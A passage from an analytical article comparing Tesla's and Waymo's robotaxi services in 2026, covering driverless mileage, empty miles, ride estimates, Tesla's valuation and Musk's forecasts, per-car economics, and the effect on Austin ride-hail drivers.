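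Between mid-October and early December, Tesla's weekly mileage rose by an average of about 160,000 miles each week. At that pace it would reach 3.9 million miles a week in March 2027, which would require about 2,900 working cars, more than twice as many as Tesla seems to have now. Waymo is expanding too. In early September, it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla had already reached Tampa in July.

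Waymo's lead in total experience is much larger, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June against Tesla's 10 million in December. Kothari observes that Tesla's early growth looks faster, since Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles. But Waymo's first 10 million miles include all its autonomous driving on public roads, while the 271.3 million includes only miles without a human driver, starting in 2020. A fair comparison of the early years would include the years Tesla spent developing FSD with drivers at the wheel.

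### Why miles are not rides

Waymo's and Tesla's driverless miles both include some without passengers on board. Waymo defines its "rider-only" miles as miles driven without a human driver, so a car on its way to a pickup, a charger or a busier neighbourhood adds to the total just as a paid trip does.

Growth in mileage does not always mean growth in ridership, because a large share of miles can be driven empty. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles from July to September had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Its mileage rose 18 percent while the number of rides fell 3 percent, to 4.08 million.

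Hubbard suggests several possible reasons for Waymo's empty driving. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars into areas it was about to open. It had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which may have left its cars poorly distributed. Tesla was adding cars and opening new areas even faster in the autumn, so it probably had a lot of empty driving as well, but it hasn't published what share of its driving was empty.

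Waymo's California rides averaged 4.25 miles with a passenger aboard. Including empty driving, the company drove 8.2 miles for each completed ride, up more than 20 percent from about 6.7 in the previous quarter. Because miles per ride can change that much in three months, Tesla's 8 percent lead in the Austin chart couldn't have shown which company carried more people, even if both figures had come from the same week.

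Detours further distort the comparison by adding to Tesla's mileage, as on the 70-minute trip to the Domain. Even without detours, Tesla may need more miles per ride than Waymo because trips tend to be longer in a service area that includes distant suburbs.

Ride counts would settle the comparison, but only Waymo has published any. In September, its busiest month in California so far, it completed 1,528,823 rides there, or about 357,000 a week. Nationally, it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 500,000 by June. Herger (2026) suggested in *4 Million Trips Per Month* that the total might be equivalent to about 920,000 a week. That looks too high. California accounted for more than half of Waymo's driverless miles in the spring, so its September rides there suggest a national total of 600,000 to 700,000 a week.

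Tesla's rides have to be estimated from its mileage, which was 1.6 million miles a week in December. If Tesla drives 8.2 miles per ride, as Waymo did in California, that comes to just under 200,000 rides a week. If its average trip is 10 miles and half of its driving is without passengers, it comes to about 80,000. Even the higher estimate is well below the number of rides Waymo completed in California alone in September.

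## What the service is meant to do for Tesla's business

By December 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were probably taking about $1.6 million a week in fares, assuming they carried passengers for half of their 1.6 million weekly miles at $2 a mile. At that rate, fares would total about $83 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of Tesla's revenue. Investors care about the service because of what they expect it to earn later.

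### The turn from cars to AI and robots

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024. On the next earnings call, Musk was asked when Tesla would sell an ordinary electric car for $25,000. "We're not making a non-Robotaxi," he replied, according to The Information.

A month after the Austin launch, Tesla (2025) told shareholders that it was beginning a transition from electric vehicles and renewable energy to "also becoming a leader in AI, robotics and related services". Musk spoke of "a critical inflection point" on the October earnings call (Webull, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Tesla's annual report for that year, *Form 10-K* (2025), puts AI first and presents carmaking as an existing operation that will help the company develop it.

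Tesla invested about $8.5 billion in factories, equipment and computing in 2025. Tesla (2026) forecast more than $25 billion for 2026, to cover data centres, factories and its own fleet of robotaxis, among other things. It had spent about $13 billion by the end of September, so it would have needed to spend another $12 billion in three months to reach the forecast. Tesla also removed the Model S and Model X production lines at its plant in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

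Tesla's car sales were falling while it made this change. Revenue from selling cars dropped from $78.5 billion in 2023 to $65.8 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition*. Just Auto reported that deliveries fell 9 percent in 2025, to 1.63 million, and CBT News reported Tesla's first annual decline in total revenue.

Elias Martinez, who runs a volunteer project that tracks FSD's mistakes, called the robotaxi launch "a distraction from the declining sales numbers" (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The timing fits his view, but Musk had been promising robotaxis since 2019, and a company that only wanted a distraction would be unlikely to triple its investment.

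The car business has since partly recovered. Tesla delivered about 1.32 million cars in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 9 percent more than a year earlier. But automotive revenue fell 3 percent in the third quarter, to $20.56 billion, because of lower prices and battery shortages (Yang, 2026, *Tesla sees Cybercab becoming a new growth bet amid declining auto revenue*).

Profit has fallen mainly because of spending on new projects. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that third-quarter operating income dropped 56 percent as spending on AI and Optimus rose. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) reports that research and development costs rose 69 percent, to $2.76 billion, while Tesla's margin on its cars improved from a year earlier. 苏 puts the fall in net profit at 43 percent, to $787 million. Yang puts it at 4 percent, to $1.7 billion, which matches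 the adjusted profit Tesla also publishes.

So far, Tesla has benefited from its self-driving work mostly through car owners. More than 75 percent of new cars delivered in North America in the third quarter came with an FSD subscription, according to 苏. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July that FSD was one of the main reasons customers came to look at the cars. Even if the robotaxis lose money for years, they can help sell cars by advertising the software.

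### How much of Tesla's value depends on it

In July 2026, Tesla's shares cost more than 166 times the annual profit per share that analysts expected, according to a Reuters story published in The Standard as *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). A later version, BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), put the company's market value at about $1.48 trillion.

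Those two numbers imply an expected profit of about $9 billion a year. At 20 times earnings, a generous price for a carmaker, Tesla would be worth about $180 billion, or 12 percent of its actual market value. This estimate undervalues the existing business, because spending on AI and robots reduces current profit. But even if that business were worth twice as much, about three quarters of Tesla's value would depend on products and services it had barely begun to sell.

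The share price doesn't separate the value investors place on robotaxis from the value they place on Optimus. At the December shareholder meeting, Musk predicted that Optimus would eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab about 15 percent, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. If he is right, robotaxis are the smaller bet, but they are the one investors can check, since people can already ride in them and Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus. By then Tesla was worth about $1.68 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻, though merger talks with Musk's rocket company SpaceX may have influenced the price.

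Tesla is more cautious about robotaxis in its accounts than its chief executive, Elon Musk, is. Musk's 2025 pay award gives him shares as the company reaches goals that include having a million robotaxis in commercial operation. To calculate the cost of the award, Tesla has to judge which goals it will probably reach within ten years. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, it named only one, the delivery of 20 million vehicles. Tesla was not yet prepared to call the robotaxi goal probable, though this doesn't mean it expects to miss it.

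### Forecasts and outcomes

Musk's forecasts for the service have nearly all been too optimistic.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | April 2019 | None in 2020; about 1,300 by December 2026 |
| Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Austin, with monitors, and the Bay Area, with drivers |
| 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | About 40 in March 2026 |
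| Seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026 | January 2026 | Two on time, three more in July |
| About a dozen states by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | Two by early December |

Condon dates the million-robotaxi promise to January 2024, but Musk made it at a Tesla event in April 2019. The forecast of seven areas, from a Tesla presentation to investors, was the least inaccurate, with only Phoenix and Las Vegas still missing in December. Elluswamy's July forecast of double-digit weekly growth in driverless miles has held up so far.

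By July 2026, Tesla's executives sounded more guarded than they had a year earlier, when Musk said that the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". The Standard reported that analysts wanted to know why growth was so slow. Barclays had written that many investors saw Tesla as "somewhat 'slow'", although its supposed advantage was being able to expand faster than its rivals. Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked what was stopping Tesla from adding more cars when it still had only dozens.

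The executives gave several reasons on the call (Tesla, 2026). Elluswamy said Tesla was opening new cities rather than filling one with cars because it wanted to prove that the software worked everywhere. Taneja said there were operational problems as well as software ones, and that Tesla wanted to solve them "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner". Moravy said regulations differed from city to city.

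Moravy's reason is the weakest, at least for Texas, where the law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla had also obtained test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but had not started a service in either state.

The shares fell 9.8 percent the next day, which took more than $140 billion off Tesla's value. The slow rollout was probably one cause, but Tesla had also reported that it was spending more cash than it brought in.

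### The case for going slowly

Musk argued on the call that one accident could set the programme back. "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news," he said, adding that regulators would immediately clamp down.

Garrett Nelson, an analyst at CFRA who has long been sceptical of Musk's forecasts, told Bloomberg that the financial and regulatory consequences of a mistake were "enormous". Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, faced such consequences after one of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in California in 2023. The state suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors eventually closed the business.

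Tesla also had little to gain from rushing. Even 500 cars each taking in $200 a day would bring in less than $40 million a year, which is trivial for a company with over $100 billion in revenue. A serious accident could cost it far more in market value, so a small fleet made commercial sense as well as being safer.

But this defence doesn't excuse the forecasts. It was already clear in July 2025 that an accident would be damaging, and Musk misjudged how soon the software would make one unlikely. That same month, a monitor had to stop a robotaxi in Austin that was about to enter a railway crossing as a train approached. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, was a Tesla enthusiast who otherwise praised the ride. According to Hetzner, Martinez's volunteers were recording a critical intervention about every 340 miles with the version of FSD that owners then had. Software with that record needed a person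 in the car. Tesla was right to be cautious, but reaching half the US population that year was never a realistic target.

### What one car could earn

Tesla doesn't report robotaxi revenue separately. Its "services and other" category brought in $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but Tesla mentions used cars, repairs, charging and insurance when explaining that category, not rides. Taneja said in July that the category also included the cost of preparing to expand the robotaxi service, which he called marginal. By then, passengers had paid for a total of 2.5 million miles, including rides in the Bay Area. Even at $3 a mile, that would be only $7.5 million since the launch.

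Tesla has changed its fares several times. It charged a flat $4.20 at launch and raised that to $6.90 three weeks later, both joke numbers. Obi found an average fare of $8.17 in the Bay Area in late 2025, which is about $1.90 a mile if those trips were as long as Waymo's in California.

Tesla has not published what it costs to run a robotaxi, so this example uses assumed figures. A Cybercab drives 200 miles a day, close to the 190 that Waymo's cars average in Austin, and passengers pay $2 a mile. The car is empty for half of those miles, roughly the same share as Waymo's cars in California, so it brings in $200 a day in fares.

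| Cost | Assumption | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $30,000, spread over 300,000 miles | 20 |
| Charging | 4 cents a mile | 8 |
| Tyres and repairs | 6 cents a mile | 12 |
| Cleaning | Once a day | 15 |
| Insurance | About $9,000 a year | 25 |
| Parking, mobile data and card fees | Fixed amount | 20 |
| Total without remote staff | | 100 |

The car therefore makes $100 a day before Tesla pays anyone to help it remotely. If a remote worker costs $35 an hour, including overheads, and the service runs 18 hours a day, Tesla pays $630 a day to keep one person on duty. That comes to about $16 per car if the person covers 40 cars, or $126 if they cover five. The next table shows the daily profit or loss per car for different staffing levels and shares of empty miles.

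| Cars per remote worker | 30 percent empty | 50 percent empty | 70 percent empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $164 | $84 | $4 |
| 10 | $117 | $37 | −$43 |
| 5 | $54 | −$26 | −$106 |
| 1 | −$450 | −$530 | −$610 |

A car that drives half its miles empty breaks even when each worker looks after about six cars. The bottom row also roughly shows the results with a safety monitor on board. The service can't make money that way at normal fares, so Tesla had to remove the monitors to have a viable business.

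Above about ten cars per worker, further savings on staff are small, and driving without passengers becomes the bigger problem. Waymo has about 43 cars per remote agent, so it has already made most of the staff savings.

The price of the car matters less than the number of cars per remote worker. If the car cost $60,000 instead of $30,000, for example because of extra sensors, it would lose another $20 a day. Going from 40 cars per worker to 10 would cost $47 a day per car. Low fares would reduce earnings more than either change. At $1 a mile, with half the miles empty, a car would take in $100 a day, leaving nothing to pay for remote staff.

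A car that spends much of the day parked also loses money, because cleaning, insurance and parking cost the same however far it drives. In September 2026, the cars Tesla had registered in Texas averaged less than 90 miles a day. If the car in the example drove 90 miles a day and each worker handled 40 cars, it would lose about $4 a day.

A Bank of America analyst asked in July whether Tesla would let other ride-hailing companies send it customers, which could keep the cars busier. Musk said Tesla would run the whole service itself and would have more demand than it could handle. That was believable for a few dozen cars, but with many thousands, Tesla may need Uber's customers more than he expects.

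Tesla is already building places to clean and charge the cars. According to Insurance Journal, the company was seeking permits for a 35,000-square-foot centre in Irving, near Dallas, where the cars would get daily cleaning and checks, and it had filed plans for a Cybercab car wash in Las Vegas. The fixed costs of these sites will be high per car until there are enough cars to use them. Musk has said the business won't be profitable before 2027.

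A profit of $84 a day is about $31,000 a year, which is very good for a car that costs $30,000. But Tesla would need about 1.8 million such cars to justify its share price with robotaxis alone, since at 30 times earnings, a value of $1.68 trillion requires an annual profit of $56 billion. This estimate leaves out tax and the cost of developing the software, and it assumes that fares would stay at $2 a mile with that many robotaxis competing for passengers.

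### Cars that belong to customers

Musk has long said that Tesla needn't own most of the robotaxis. He compares the plan to Airbnb. A software update would let owners send their cars out to carry passengers while they were at work or on holiday. "You will be able to add or subtract your car to the fleet," he said in 2025, according to Condon. Because owners would pay for the cars, Tesla could expand without buying millions of vehicles. The plan makes his forecasts of a million robotaxis more plausible, since Tesla has already sold millions of cars.

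Tesla hasn't yet launched the shared network that would include owners' cars. Owners still have to supervise FSD, and older cars would need a new computer. At the December meeting, Musk described the network again but gave no starting date. When an investor said he wanted to own a Cybercab, Musk warned him that "the taxi life is a hard life" because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars.

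Many owners would offer their cars to the service in the middle of the working day and want them back for the evening rush, when passengers need them most. Tesla would still have to provide enough cars of its own for the busiest hours, and the extra cars at midday would push down fares. Cleaning, charging and rescuing cars kept in private driveways would also be harder than doing so at a depot.

Tesla put the Cybercab on sale for $29,990 on 13 November 2026, with deliveries planned for Austin from December. Buyers must also pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription", with the first month included, according to Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. The car and subscription come to about $47,600 over five years, before electricity and insurance.

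Tesla is offering the self-driving car for personal use rather than for running a business, and only to people it has invited. Musk expects sales to grow in 2027.

Selling some Cybercabs brings Tesla money now without any need to find passengers. A private buyer pays about $31,000 once, plus roughly $3,600 a year for the subscription. In the example above, a busy Cybercab makes Tesla about $31,000 a year and could do so for four years, so Tesla would do better to keep every Cybercab if it could keep them all that busy. But it can probably build them much faster than its service can use them. Its Texas factory has equipment to build more than 125,000 a year, and the service had only about 1,000 in December.

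### Drivers in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis can't have taken much work from Austin's ride-hail drivers before the autumn of 2026, because they drove far fewer miles there than Waymo's. If robotaxis reduced drivers' earnings in that period, Waymo caused nearly all of the drop.

Tesla's robotaxis drove 438,000 miles a week in Austin in mid-October and probably gave 22,000 to 53,000 rides a week. A full-time driver who gives two rides an hour completes about 80 a week, so the robotaxis were doing the work of roughly 270 to 670 full-time drivers. The service puts fewer jobs than that at risk, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

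Mileage can't show whether drivers earned less per hour, worked fewer hours or quit. A researcher could separate Tesla's effect from Waymo's by comparing drivers' earnings in the outer suburbs that only Tesla serves with earnings in central Austin, where both companies operate.
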